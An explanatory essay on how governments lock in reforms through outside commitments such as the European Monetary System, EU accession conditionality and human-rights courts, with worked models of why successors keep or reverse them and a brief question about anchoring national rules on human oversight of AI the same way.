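# Anchoring domestic reforms in EU membership and international commitments, and whether AI safeguards could be anchored the same way

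## What it means to anchor a reform abroad

An external anchor is an outside commitment that makes a domestic reform harder to reverse. For example, a government that has capped its deficit or freed its courts from ministers' control joins an international organisation or signs a treaty that requires the same thing. A later government can still undo the reform, but it would also break an international commitment and could be penalised from abroad. Binding one's successors in this way is usually called lock-in. Italian governments did it with European monetary agreements from 1979, and the post-communist governments of Central Europe did it in the 1990s with the prospect of joining the European Union (EU). Backsliding is the weakening or undoing of a reform after its adoption, either openly, by repeal, or in practice, when officials stop applying a law that is still in force.

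### Why people doubt that a reform will last

A parliament can repeal whatever the previous one passed. In *The new EU Member States*, a European Central Bank conference volume, the economist Gérard Roland charted the reforms of ten post-communist countries and found one clear reversal of price liberalisation. Bulgaria freed its prices early, went back on the policy in 1995–96 when the Communists returned to power, and freed them again after the Communists lost an election.

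Fear of repeal harms a reform even if the repeal never happens. A company deciding whether to build a factory under a friendlier law has to consider whether the law will last until the loan is repaid. Schönfelder and Wagner (2015), in *The impact of European integration on institutional development*, recount an argument economists made about Central Europe in the 1990s, that investors act on a reform only if they expect it to be permanent. Each investor also needs to believe that the others expect the same, since a lone factory in an economy nobody else trusts will not earn much. The growth a reform produces therefore depends partly on whether people expect it to last. If they expect repeal, they hold back, the results disappoint, and the opposition has a better case for repeal.

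The reformer needs a credible commitment, meaning a promise that people believe because they can see that the reformer will still want to keep it, or will have to, when the time comes. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government that stays free to choose the best policy at every moment will do worse than it could, even if it has sound aims and good information.

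One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose that everyone would be better off with no houses on it, and the government announces that it will build no dams or levees there. If people believed the announcement, no sensible person would build. But people can foresee that once a few hundred families have moved in, the levees will be worth their cost and the government will want to build them. So people build houses, and the army engineers then build the levees. The government has acted reasonably at each step and ended up with the outcome it wanted to avoid. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce now is no longer the best one to carry out later.

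The formal version needs only two periods. The government sets policy π₁ today and π₂ tomorrow, while people make decisions x₁ today and x₂ tomorrow. The decision x₁ (whether to build) depends on what people expect π₂ (the levee) to be. By tomorrow, x₁ has already been made, so a government choosing the best π₂ takes it as given and ignores the effect of π₂ on x₁, which was the purpose of the announcement. The π₂ that is best to announce today is also the best one to choose tomorrow only if tomorrow's policy has no influence on what people do today, or if that influence makes no difference to welfare.

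Writing the promise down as a rule may not be enough to make a government keep it. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives "no flood relief, period" as an example of a strict rule, but a legislature that adopted it could drop it the week after a flood. Something has to make dropping it unattractive. Kydland and Prescott similarly argue that future policymakers have no incentive to consider how people's expectations of their choices affect decisions made now.

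The government in this theory has the same aims throughout, and it binds itself because it may later be tempted to depart from its own plan. A reformer who fears the next election worries instead about a successor who disagrees. The same device may work for both, but using it against a successor needs a different justification, because it overrides what later voters may want rather than getting the government a result it prefers itself.

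### From borrowed monetary discipline to the "outside anchor"

The idea of gaining commitment from abroad developed from work on inflation, another of Kydland and Prescott's examples. A government can raise output and employment for a while by letting prices rise faster than workers and firms expected. But workers learn to expect this and ask for higher wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

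Giavazzi and Pagano (1988), in *The Advantage of Tying One's Hands*, asked why a country whose public doubted the government's promises of low inflation would join the European Monetary System (EMS), whose members held their exchange rates close to one another. They argued that joining made the promises credible because it penalized inflation. With the exchange rate fixed, every point of inflation above the average made a country's exports more expensive. Governments periodically reset the rates, but high-inflation countries got devaluations too small to restore their competitiveness. Between 1978 and 1986, Denmark lost 9 percent in competitiveness against Germany in this way and Italy lost 11 percent. In their account, the public knew that inflation would now hurt exporters and that the government cared about exporters, so it believed the promise of low inflation and stopped demanding wage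 rises in advance.

In their model, a government outside the system ends up with inflation of c/a, where c is its gain from surprising the public and a is its dislike of inflation. Under a permanently fixed exchange rate, inflation falls to (c − h/ρ)/a, where h is the weight the government gives to its exporters' competitiveness and ρ is the rate at which it discounts the future. Membership doesn't discipline a government that cares nothing for exporters (h = 0), and it does very little to discipline one that thinks only of the next few months (a high ρ). The gain in credibility would also vanish if the government could count on devaluations large enough to cancel its losses. The result also requires the public to expect membership to last.

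*Can the European Monetary System Be Copied Outside Europe?* (1988) argues that it cannot, because the institutions of the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, depended on stable exchange rates. Other countries joining a free-standing currency agreement would not have had this reason to keep their rates stable.

Italians call this strategy *vincolo esterno*, or external constraint. Its best-known advocate was Guido Carli, governor of the Bank of Italy until 1975 and later treasury minister, whose 1993 memoirs open with a section titled "The external constraint that saved us three times". Paolo Savona, an economist who worked with Carli, describes the reasoning in *La centralità del vincolo esterno nella politica economica italiana* (Savona, 2025). After the war, Carli wanted Italy to join the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank to stabilize the lira and finance rebuilding.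 By the late 1970s, as head of the employers' federation, he had stopped believing that the country could reform from within, because its business leaders kept pressing politicians for help. The third rescue was to be the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which set limits on deficits and debt and led to the euro. To be free to sign it, Carli accepted a substantial increase in pensions, even though this ran against the fiscal restraint the treaty required.

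*Reshaping the external constraint*, a history of Italy's part in the EMS, describes how membership replaced the ordinary pressures of the balance of payments and the exchange rate with a "semi-legal" constraint built into the governance of the European Community. Savona similarly complains that Maastricht gave supranational officials the job of imposing discipline that markets had imposed before.

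Italy's experience is weak support for anchoring reform abroad. Baccaro and D'Antoni (2022), in *Tying Your Hands and Getting Stuck?*, report that public debt rose from 60 percent of national income at the end of 1981 to 132 percent in 2013, although the Maastricht target was 60 percent. In September 1992, a few months after the treaty was signed, Italy had to leave the EMS exchange-rate mechanism and let the lira float. Baccaro and D'Antoni argue that Italy's long stagnation would probably have been shallower without the external constraint, though they allow that a better-managed version might have turned out well. They acknowledge that this judgement is counterfactual. Their account of the politics is harder to dismiss. A few senior officials negotiated Maastricht with little public attention, and Carli later called it a chance to liberalise the economy without an open fight with the country's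 two mass parties, the Christian Democrats and the Communists. Savona says that elites chose all three of Carli's constraints. Carli hoped that Italians would come to accept the last of them and pass the discipline on to their politicians, but Savona says this did not happen.

The phrase "outside anchor" comes from a 1997 paper by Erik Berglöf and Gérard Roland on the post-communist countries. In his later chapter for the ECB volume, Roland asks why Central Europe recovered faster than Russia when their policies had been broadly similar. The Czech Republic, for example, had tried mass privatisation, as Russia did. Yet by 2001 the new EU members had more or less regained their pre-transition output, while the former Soviet republics of the Commonwealth of Independent States were still more than 30 percent below theirs. Roland gives two reasons for the difference. Citizens of the former satellite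 states wanted to leave the Soviet orbit and join the West, so they were more willing to accept painful reform. The EU also attached conditions to entry, and a government that failed to meet them risked delay or rejection.

Other explanations include the longer Soviet experience of communism (70 years against 40) and differences in natural resources, and Roland concedes that nobody can rerun the 1990s without the EU. Investors moved early. According to the World Bank's *Institutions and EU accession*, the stock of foreign direct investment in the countries that joined in 2004 more than quadrupled between 1997 and the year of entry. Privatisation was also drawing in foreign buyers at the time, so some of that money would have come anyway. Campos (2021), in *The EU Anchor Thesis*, repeats Berglöf and Roland's point that the EU has weak powers of enforcement but gives outsiders strong incentives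 to join. This combination matters a good deal for what happened later.

### Who can impose the price

In both the monetary case and the EU case, an enforcer outside the country can take away something that the government or its voters value. Trade agreements, investment treaties, and treaties on human rights or arms work the same way. These arrangements differ mainly in who the enforcer is and what it can take away.

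Before a country joins the EU, the existing member states are the enforcers, and any one of them can keep it out. After it joins, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can take it to the EU's court, which can fine it. The other governments can also hold back funds or, in the extreme case, suspend its vote.

In a trade agreement, the partner government enforces the commitments. If a country backslides, the partner can restore the tariffs it had agreed to drop, and the country's exporters lose customers. Mexican reformers had this prospect in mind when they negotiated the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA).

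An investment treaty lets private foreign investors enforce a state's commitments by bringing claims against it before an international tribunal. The tribunal will not normally restore the old law, but it can order compensation, which the investor can try to collect from the state's assets abroad.

Under a human-rights treaty, individuals can complain to an international court or committee, whose rulings can require the state to pay damages and can harm its reputation. Under an arms treaty, the other parties enforce the terms and can respond to a breach by imposing sanctions or by no longer observing the limits themselves.

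A reformer could also anchor a reform at home, by writing it into the constitution or handing it to an independent agency such as a central bank. Both make the reform harder to reverse, but the people who protect it are subject to the government they are supposed to restrain. A party with a large enough majority can amend the constitution or fill the court that interprets it. An agency usually rests on an ordinary statute, and ministers often choose its head. At the conference behind the ECB volume, the economist Sylvester Eijffinger warned that the legal independence of central banks in the new member states did not guarantee their independence in practice. A foreign enforcer does not owe its job to the domestic majority, but it generally cannot stop a repeal from taking effect. A constitutional court can strike down a law, whereas most treaties only impose consequences for it, and a government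 willing to accept them may go ahead. EU law is a partial exception, because national courts must set aside domestic statutes that conflict with it.

### How a country joins the EU

Any European state that respects the EU's democratic values may apply to join. To be admitted, it must meet the Copenhagen criteria, which the leaders of the member states adopted in Copenhagen in 1993 and strengthened in Madrid in 1995. EUR-Lex's *Accession criteria (Copenhagen criteria)* lists three requirements. A candidate needs stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It also needs a functioning market economy that can withstand competition inside the EU. And it must be able to take on the obligations of membership, which in practice means having an administration that can apply the acquis.

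The acquis is the whole body of EU law. *The future of EU enlargement*, a report by the British House of Lords' European Union Committee, counts 35 chapters in it, each covering a field such as taxation, fisheries or the courts. A candidate has to adopt all of it, so "negotiation" is a slightly misleading word. The talks deal mostly with when and how the candidate will comply, and much less with what the rules should be.

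The European Commission's *Steps towards joining* describes how a country joins the EU. Once the member states have recognised a country as a candidate, they must agree unanimously on a framework for the talks. The Commission then screens each chapter of EU law with the candidate to see how far the candidate's laws fall short, and may recommend conditions (opening benchmarks) that the country must meet before talks on that chapter begin. Most chapters also have closing benchmarks, and no chapter closes until every member government is satisfied. Once all the chapters have closed, the two sides draw up an accession treaty. It contains the terms of entry, any transition periods and any safeguard clauses, which allow measures against a new member that fails to keep its commitments. The treaty needs the support of the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council, where the governments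 sit. The candidate and every existing member must then ratify it, by parliamentary vote or referendum. After signing the treaty and before joining, the country may speak in EU bodies but cannot vote.

Since 2020 the EU has grouped the chapters into six clusters. The cluster called Fundamentals opens first and closes last, and progress on it sets the pace for the rest of the negotiations, according to *EU and Ukraine open first accession negotiations cluster*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Ukraine began talks on Fundamentals in Luxembourg on 15 June 2026 and later opened another cluster, according to Press Club Brussels' *EU opens accession negotiations with Ukraine on external relations policies*. Ukraine's courts and rule of law therefore stay under examination until the talks end, and any existing member can halt the process if standards slip.

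### The question for AI safeguards

National rules on artificial intelligence are as easy to repeal as any others. A parliament can pass an ordinary statute that requires human oversight, meaning that a person can understand, stop or override what an AI system does. It can also limit AI autonomy by listing decisions or actions that a system may not take without a human. A later parliament, under pressure from firms or faster-moving rivals abroad, can repeal these rules or widen the exceptions until they have little effect. An outside commitment could protect them, as the prospect of EU membership once protected market and democratic reforms in Central Europe, only if someone abroad cared whether people in that country could still overrule an AI system and controlled something its next government would be unwilling to lose.

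## How an outside commitment raises the price of reversal

A government that inherits an anchored reform and wants to undo it can repeal the reform while staying in the treaty and risk enforcement, or it can leave the treaty first and then repeal the reform. A simple calculation shows how the government's losses under the two routes relate. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from any published study.

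### The successor's calculation

Let B be what the new government gains from repeal, for instance control over the courts or the support of an industry that disliked the old rule. D is the domestic cost, meaning the lost votes, lawsuits and strikes it can expect from groups that rely on the reform. If the government breaks the treaty, there is a chance q that the enforcer acts, and the sanction is then S. Breach is worth:

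B − qS − D

If the government leaves instead, it pays E, the value of whatever else the treaty gave the country, and it has to wait n years until its exit takes effect. A gain that comes later counts for less, so each year of waiting multiplies B by a discount factor d, a number a little below one. Leaving first is worth:

dⁿB − E − D

The reform survives only if both results are below zero. Suppose B is 10, D is 2, S is 40, E is 6 and d is 0.9, in whatever units a politician uses to weigh votes against money.

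| Route | Sum | Worth to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Breach, with a 30 percent chance that the enforcer acts | 10 − (0.3 × 40) − 2 | −4 |
| Breach, with a 10 percent chance | 10 − (0.1 × 40) − 2 | +4 |
| Exit that takes effect after one year | (0.9 × 10) − 6 − 2 | +1 |
| Exit that takes effect after twenty years | (0.9²⁰ × 10) − 6 − 2 | about −6.8 |

Without any treaty, repeal would be worth 8. An enforcer who acts 30 percent of the time is enough to deter open breach, but if the treaty lets members leave after a year, the government leaves instead and comes out slightly ahead. Doubling the sanction to 80 would not help, because a state that has left no longer faces it. The strength of the anchor therefore depends on whichever route, breach or exit, hurts the government less. With these numbers, a two-year wait leaves exit barely worthwhile (+0.1), and a three-year wait removes the incentive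 to leave. Notice periods and survival clauses both work by lengthening this wait.

Whether the government breaches depends heavily on q, the chance of enforcement. Even if the sanction is 40 and the gain only 10, the government will risk a breach whenever q is below 20 percent. Negotiators can write the sanction, S, into a treaty, but they have much less control over q, which depends on whether the enforcer is still willing to act years later, when it may lose trade or an ally by doing so.

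The calculation also assumes that the sanction arrives at once. If it takes four years, its expected weight drops from 12 to 7.9, and breach becomes slightly worthwhile. For a government that thinks only of the next election, with d at 0.7, the same late sanction weighs only 2.9, and breach is worth about 5. But this government would not choose the one-year exit, which is now worth −1, because it dislikes waiting for its gain. Long notice periods therefore deter short-sighted governments from exiting, but slow courts make breach more attractive to them.

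D is the only loss that appears in both sums. Raising it from 2 to 4 lowers the value of breach to −6 and the value of the one-year exit from +1 to −1. A treaty that gives people inside the country a reason or the legal means to defend the reform makes both breach and exit less attractive.

### Where the costs come from

The most direct consequence of reversing a reform is the loss of a benefit from abroad, such as low tariffs or EU funds. This loss belongs in S if the enforcer withdraws the benefit as a penalty and in E if the country gives it up by leaving. A treaty that only obliges a state to keep its reform provides little to withdraw, so both terms are small. This may partly explain why agreements on trade and finance have a better record than others. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, a commentary that draws on research by Hoffman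 and colleagues, notes that treaties in other fields have often missed their aims and that an enforcement mechanism is the main thing drafters can add to make a treaty more effective.

The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), in force since 1953, has a court in Strasbourg whose judgments governments have a legal duty to follow. Moravcsik (2000), in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes*, reports that governments had responded to its rulings by amending laws, reopening trials and paying damages to the people whose rights they had violated. When the court ruled against Britain's exclusion of gay people from its armed forces, the British government immediately said it would comply. Governments can bring cases against one another under the convention but almost never do, so nearly all the cases come from individuals. This probably raises q, because a foreign ministry may let a breach pass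 for the sake of an alliance, but a prisoner with a grievance, or an investor with a claim under an investment treaty, has no such reason to drop the case.

Breaking some commitments may harm a state even though they carry no formal sanction. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty promise, among other things, not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. The IMF does not directly reward states for accepting or punish them for refusing, and a state cannot formally withdraw its acceptance. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, recounts the political scientist Beth Simmons's explanation of why states accept it anyway. Simmons argued that markets doubt a government will keep payments free, so the government makes a public promise, and breaking that promise would damage its reputation.

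Reputation is a risky way to bind a successor, even though Downs and Jones call it the linchpin of the dominant theory of how states cooperate without a central authority. Losing the trust of foreign investors hurts a government that wants to borrow from them, but a party that won its election by promising to defy foreign bankers may even gain from a quarrel with them.

Reputation matters at home too. Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse (2013), in *Human Rights Institutions, Sovereignty Costs and Democratization*, argue that people in new democracies are likely to know which international bodies their country has joined. Some leaders who go back on these commitments therefore risk a backlash from their own public, whether or not the other members punish them. According to Moravcsik, most of the ECHR's founders expected enforcement to be mainly domestic. The international court would draw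 attention to violations, and the response would come from politics within each country. British officials, who opposed a compulsory court, worried that the convention would mobilise groups in Britain, and had little fear of foreign governments interfering.

### Which governments ask to be bound

A government that anchors a reform binds itself as well as its successors, so it needs a reason to accept the constraints. Moravcsik argues that it will accept them when it values protection against its future opponents more than the freedom it gives up (the "sovereignty cost"). Long-established democracies have little to gain, since they don't expect to become dictatorships and would only expose their own laws to challenge. Dictatorships have no democratic institutions to protect. A new democracy that still has powerful enemies at home should therefore be the most eager for a binding international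 court.

Two older theories predicted otherwise. One held that powerful democracies press human-rights treaties on weaker states, and the other that long-standing democracies persuade other states to accept them. Under either theory, Britain should have led the campaign for the ECHR.

Moravcsik compared these predictions using the negotiations of 1949–50. He counted a government as a supporter of binding enforcement only if it wanted both compulsory jurisdiction for the court and a right of petition for every individual. All six new democracies met this test: Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy and West Germany, which took an active part although it had no vote. Of the seven countries that had been democratic since before 1920, only Belgium did, after a late change of position. Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden were opposed, and Luxembourg either opposed the enforcement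 measures or abstained. Greece and Turkey, neither securely democratic, were also opposed.

The supporters' speeches fit this pattern. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, the convention's chief French advocate, asked whether Fascism would have triumphed in Italy if the murder of Matteotti, a socialist politician who opposed Mussolini, had led to an international trial. He was also thinking of contemporary France, where the Communist Party was winning more votes than any other party. The Italian delegate Benvenuti argued that totalitarian movements were most dangerous where democracy was not yet firmly established.

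British ministers and officials saw only the drawbacks. One ministerial brief warned that the right of petition would invite "Communists, crooks, and cranks of every type" to bring cases. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told his negotiators to veto a compulsory right of petition even if no other country agreed. Britain succeeded in making both the right of petition and the court's jurisdiction optional, and it also sought a clause letting any state withdraw on six months' notice. In terms of the calculation above, it was trying to keep both q and n low.

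Moravcsik has better evidence about the governments that opposed a binding court than about those that supported it. The confidential papers he cites come from Britain, an opponent. For the supporters, he relies mostly on what their representatives said in public, where protecting democracy was a respectable reason to give. His sample is also only fifteen governments, though the pattern would hold even if a borderline case such as France or Turkey were reclassified.

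Moravcsik expects lock-in elsewhere under three conditions. The government must be unsure of its political future, other governments must broadly share its position, and the international arrangement must give people at home a reason to support the existing policy. None of these conditions requires the policy to be liberal. He suggests that the monarchies of the Holy Alliance used cooperation this way against liberalism and nationalism in the nineteenth century, and that the communist governments of Eastern Europe later did the same through the Warsaw Pact.

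### Testing the claim beyond postwar Europe

Simmons, in *Why Commit?*, looked for the same pattern worldwide. Her main test used the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a United Nations treaty that came into force in 1976. She scored each country's commitment every year, starting at zero for no action and adding points for signing, ratifying and accepting optional provisions, such as letting individuals complain to the treaty's committee. If Moravcsik's argument held generally, unstable democracies should have scored higher than stable ones.

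Every kind of democracy committed itself more than non-democracies did but, contrary to the lock-in argument, the estimated effect was nearly four times as large for countries that had been democratic since the First World War as for unstable democracies (1.39 against 0.38). Simmons then measured how much a country's level of democracy had fluctuated and how much it had improved over the previous five years, but neither measure reliably supported the argument. Among five other UN treaties, only the results for the convention against torture supported it, and the difference was small.

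The commitments of a country's neighbours were a better predictor. States tended to go about as far as others in their region, which Simmons takes as a sign of social pressure or persuasion. Left-wing governments also committed themselves further, while countries with a British legal heritage committed themselves less. Simmons suggests that judges and officials in common-law systems, where much of the law comes from past rulings, are wary of treaties that might disturb it. This could help explain Britain's resistance in 1950, but it doesn't explain Sweden's or Norway's, and Ireland, a common-law country, supported the court. Simmons accepts Moravcsik's account of postwar Europe and doubts only that it applies more widely.

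However, the UN treaties may not be a fair test. The ICCPR's committee can review complaints but cannot issue binding judgments. A treaty that does little to restrain its members gives a democrat who fears reversal no special reason to join and a dictator little reason to stay out. Simmons notes that the loss of sovereignty may be more real in the European system than in the UN ones.

Hafner-Burton and colleagues measured how demanding institutions are by scoring 57 international organisations and 36 UN treaties on ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the institution refers to specific human-rights law, publishes reports on its members, consults outside groups, or has a court or can expel members. The League of Arab States scored 2, the UN convention on discrimination against women 6, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe 8. Between 1945 and 2000, countries that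 had recently moved towards democracy were no more likely than others to join any human-rights institution. But the institutions they joined were about twice as demanding as those other countries joined. The result held when the researchers left out EU members.

This supports the idea that new democracies seek binding commitments, but it doesn't establish their motive. Hafner-Burton and colleagues give two other possible reasons for joining. These countries may want to show voters and foreign investors that they are sincere, or they may be responding to offers from richer democracies, since the EU all but requires applicants to join various human-rights bodies. All three motives lead to the same choices, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot observe motives directly.

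The sharpest criticism of these studies concerns what they count as handing over power. Hill, in *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty*, points out that Moravcsik measured support for creating a strong court, which does not bind a government until it accepts the court's authority. Italy and France supported such a court in 1950 but did not accept its authority until 1973 and 1974. Britain accepted it in 1966, and Denmark, which had opposed compulsory jurisdiction, did so in 1953. Hill also objects that the ten-question index gives every feature equal weight and covers human-rights courts alongside bodies only loosely connected with human rights, such as NATO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

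Hill's own test is based on when countries accepted the jurisdiction of a regional human-rights court. It covers 41 members of the Council of Europe from 1950 to 1998 and 29 members of the Organization of American States from 1969 to 2004. Autocracies did not accept a court's jurisdiction. In the Americas, governments often accepted soon after a return to democracy. Uruguay accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction about seven weeks after its new president took office in March 1985. Chile's first elected government after Pinochet took five months, and Argentina's, after the fall of its military rulers, took about nine. The United States, Canada and Jamaica, all long-standing democracies, never accepted. Several of the countries that stayed out have common-law systems, but the pattern remained when Hill controlled for legal tradition.

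The European results are weaker. Spain, Portugal and Greece all accepted the Strasbourg court within five years of their return to elections in the 1970s, but many stable democracies had accepted it early too. The next large group of new democracies arrived in the 1990s, just as the Council of Europe was making the court compulsory, so it is hard to separate what they wanted from what the Council required.

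For comparison, Hill ran the same analysis on the ICCPR and found little sign of lock-in. El Salvador, for example, ratified it in 1979 under a mostly military junta, as a civil war was beginning. Hill's finding partly reconciles Simmons's results with Moravcsik's. New democracies seem to seek commitments that someone can enforce, while governments of many kinds will sign commitments that no one can.

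### Would they have kept the reform anyway?

States keep most of the treaties they sign, but this doesn't show that the treaties constrain them, because governments usually sign what they already intend to do. Researchers call this the selection problem. Von Stein compares it to testing a drug by letting people decide whether to take it. Sick people would be more likely to take it, so comparing them later with the people who didn't would reveal little about the drug's effect. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance is generally high, but argued that this is often because states write treaties that ask little of them.

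Von Stein's own case is Article VIII of the IMF treaty. Simmons had found that countries bound by it were up to 27 percent less likely than others to restrict payments, after allowing for economic conditions and other measurable differences. Using the same records, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, von Stein examined how signatories behaved before they signed. About four years before signing, the share with restrictions fell from 70 percent to 31 percent. From then until they signed, they behaved no differently from countries that had already signed. The IMF usually urged members to remove their restrictions before accepting the obligation.

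Von Stein then used a statistical method designed to account for influences that can't be measured directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets. With this method, the treaty itself appeared to have little power to constrain. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that her method relies on strong assumptions about how those influences are distributed. They also argued that a treaty can attract states that are already willing and still constrain them later.

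Countries that open up before signing may do so in order to qualify, in which case the prospect of signing caused the reforms even though signing itself added little. This is less plausible for Article VIII, which brings no direct reward, than for a treaty that brings a valuable one.

Selection also matters somewhat differently for lock-in than for compliance in general. The government that signs a commitment already wants the reform, so its compliance while in power does not show whether the commitment would bind a later government with different aims. The useful comparison is between successors that inherit the commitment and similar governments that do not.

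*When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren, 2009) came close to making this comparison for Article VIII. The study matched signatories with similar non-signatories and looked at what happened when power moved from right to left, since left-wing governments have tended to be readier to control the movement of money. After such a change, the commitment had a smaller but still significant effect. Matching can only balance differences that researchers can measure, so von Stein's concern about hidden ones remains. But it is harder to argue that a country would have kept its payments free anyway when the party that made the promise is no longer in office.

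## Before joining the EU: reforms in exchange for membership

A country that joins the EU gains full access to the market it trades with most, large transfers of money and a vote on the rules, whereas accepting the IMF's rule on free payments brings no direct benefit. Vachudova (2001), in *The Leverage of International Institutions on Democratizing States*, argues that sovereign states had never before volunteered for such extensive demands, or such intrusive checks, to enter an international institution. The EU uses conditionality, which means it grants a benefit only if a country carries out stated reforms. Because entry comes last, the existing members can withhold the benefit for years while they watch what the candidate does.

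### From the first report to the last chapter

In 1997 the European Commission began publishing a yearly report on each candidate's progress. But according to Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, the EU had good opportunities to press the countries that joined in 2004 for politically painful reforms only when it was deciding whether to open or conclude negotiations. It has since created many more, and candidates now face opening, interim and closing benchmarks. *Reform Without Transformation* (2025), a study of the Western Balkans, explains that since 2020 the EU has also been able to pause or reverse the talks if a candidate undoes its reforms.

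Croatia and Serbia show how these steps work. The EU made the start of Croatia's negotiations depend on the arrest of Ante Gotovina, a general wanted for war crimes, and Croatia cooperated with the international tribunal. In December 2010, near the end of the talks, police arrested former prime minister Ivo Sanader, who came from the governing party, in a corruption case. In 2011 the EU told Serbia that it would not advance toward membership without a constructive dialogue with Kosovo. Serbia complied, and the Commission promptly recommended it for candidate status. These concessions were hard for the governments to make, but each earned a specific step toward membership that was only months away.

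### The external incentives model

The standard account of why candidates comply comes from Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004), in *Governance by Conditionality*. Their external incentives model treats accession as a bargain. A government adopts EU rules if the reward is worth more to it than the domestic cost of adopting them. Four things affect that judgement:

- how clearly the EU has stated its conditions
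- how large the reward is and how soon it will come
- how credible the EU is, both in its promise to admit a country that complies and in its threat to keep out one that doesn't
- what the reform costs the government at home, in lost votes, coalition partners or control

The argument can be put as a formula, although Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier do not use one. Let R be the value of membership, t the number of years until entry, d the yearly discount factor used earlier, and C the domestic cost of reform. Let p be the chance of admission if the government reforms and r the chance if it does not. It reforms if:

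dᵗ(p − r)R > C

Suppose R is 40, C is 10, d is 0.9 and entry is five years away.

| Situation | p | r | Expected gain from reforming | Reform? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable promise and threat | 0.9 | 0.1 | 18.9 | Yes |
| The same, but entry is fifteen years away | 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.6 | No |
| The government doubts the promise | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.4 | No |
| The government doubts the threat | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.4 | No |

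A candidate that is almost sure to get in has as little reason to reform as one that is almost sure to be kept out. The EU finds it hard to avoid both problems. The less it needs a candidate, the more credible its threat to refuse entry, but the less credible its promise of membership. As talks advance and the EU puts money and effort into the candidate, the promise becomes more credible and the threat less so. A rival power that offers something comparable on easier terms would also weaken the threat.

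In their early work on Central and Eastern Europe, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found that credibility mattered most. Domestic cost mattered mainly for political conditions, such as fair treatment of minorities, and clarity mainly for technical rules. The 2017 review used other researchers' studies to test whether the model held for countries that had already joined and for the candidates of south-eastern Europe. Summarising the published version in *Why the EU should open accession negotiations with Albania and North Macedonia*, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2019) conclude that credibility is the only factor that fully matches the pattern of compliance. The review treats clarity as a secondary influence. Reform in the Balkan candidates slowed even though the EU had made its demands more precise and its monitoring tighter.

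The review also revised the original model's assumption that EU conditions always have a downside for governments, since some governments welcome them as a way to overcome domestic opponents. Contrary to one of the model's predictions, most new members kept complying with the EU's market rules after entry, often better than older members did. In the published version, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier also concede that the model's factors are very abstract and that the model takes favourable background conditions for granted.

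The credibility of the membership promise is also hard to measure separately from its supposed effects, because a government that reforms will seem to have believed the promise. The review partly avoids this circularity by using evidence of credibility from the member states, such as vetoes, referendum laws and opinion polls.

### What changed in the candidate countries

Vachudova compared Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Bulgaria and Romania in the 1990s. She distinguished the EU's passive leverage, the attraction of membership, from its active leverage, the deliberate use of conditions. From 1989 to 1994 the EU had only passive leverage, and it made little difference. Where a strong opposition to communism had taken power in 1989, governments were already reforming. Elsewhere, nationalist governments said they wanted to join but kept mistreating minorities and enriching their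 friends.

After 1995 the EU openly criticised these governments and left them out of the negotiations. The nationalists lost elections in Romania in 1996, Bulgaria in 1997 and Slovakia in 1998. According to Vachudova, EU pressure had hardly any direct effect on the governments and worked instead through voters and opposition parties, which could campaign on getting the country into Europe. A comparison of six countries cannot separate this effect from everything else that influenced voters. Bulgarians, for example, were also judging a government that had just reversed price liberalisation. But Slovakia's later record fits her account. *The Changing Faces of Europeanisation* (Beblavý and Sičáková-Beblavá, 2014) found that the EU had almost no influence on corruption there before 1999 and a strong positive influence from then until the country joined in 2004.

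The political scientist Mert Kartal reached a similar conclusion about corruption with a larger sample. *Accounting for the bad apples* (Kartal, 2014) compares post-communist countries that applied to the EU with those that did not, from 1995 to 2012. The applicants made significant progress before entry and lost much of it afterwards. *Preventing Backsliding in Post-Communist Europe* (Kartal, 2016) gives the size of the panel as 27 countries. *Why the EU should work with opposition parties to avoid democratic backsliding* (Kartal, 2020) attributes the progress to pressure from opposition parties. When the EU was popular and criticised a government, the opposition could win votes by taking the EU's side. This pressure predicted progress on corruption even after Kartal controlled for the membership offer, and it faded after entry as the EU became less popular. Minority rights did not slide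 in the same way, apparently because parties representing minorities stayed in parliament and kept pressing for those rights.

The two explanations depend on each other, although this one appears to contradict Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, who stress the EU's promises and threats. An opposition party can blame the government for endangering membership only if voters think membership is a real possibility. In the earlier calculation of what a government loses by reversing reforms, the prospect of joining raised both D, the domestic cost, and the sanction from abroad.

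The broadest measure of candidates' reforms comes from Campos and László Bruszt, who turned the Commission's yearly reports on 17 candidates into scores from 1 (severe deficiencies) to 4 (the level of existing members). They scored both the capacity and the independence of each country's courts, civil service and competition authority. Five of these six measures improved clearly over nine years, all but the independence of the courts. Countries that had not yet joined started from about the same level as the eventual members but improved much more slowly, which Campos suggests may reflect weaker faith in the promise of membership.

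These scores have weaknesses. The Commission wrote the reports while it was running the enlargement, and every country in the sample was a candidate, so there is no comparison group without a prospect of joining. The reports also stop when a country joins. To cover part of what they miss, Schönfelder and Wagner used the World Bank's governance indicators, and found that the prospect of membership improved institutions but membership itself did not.

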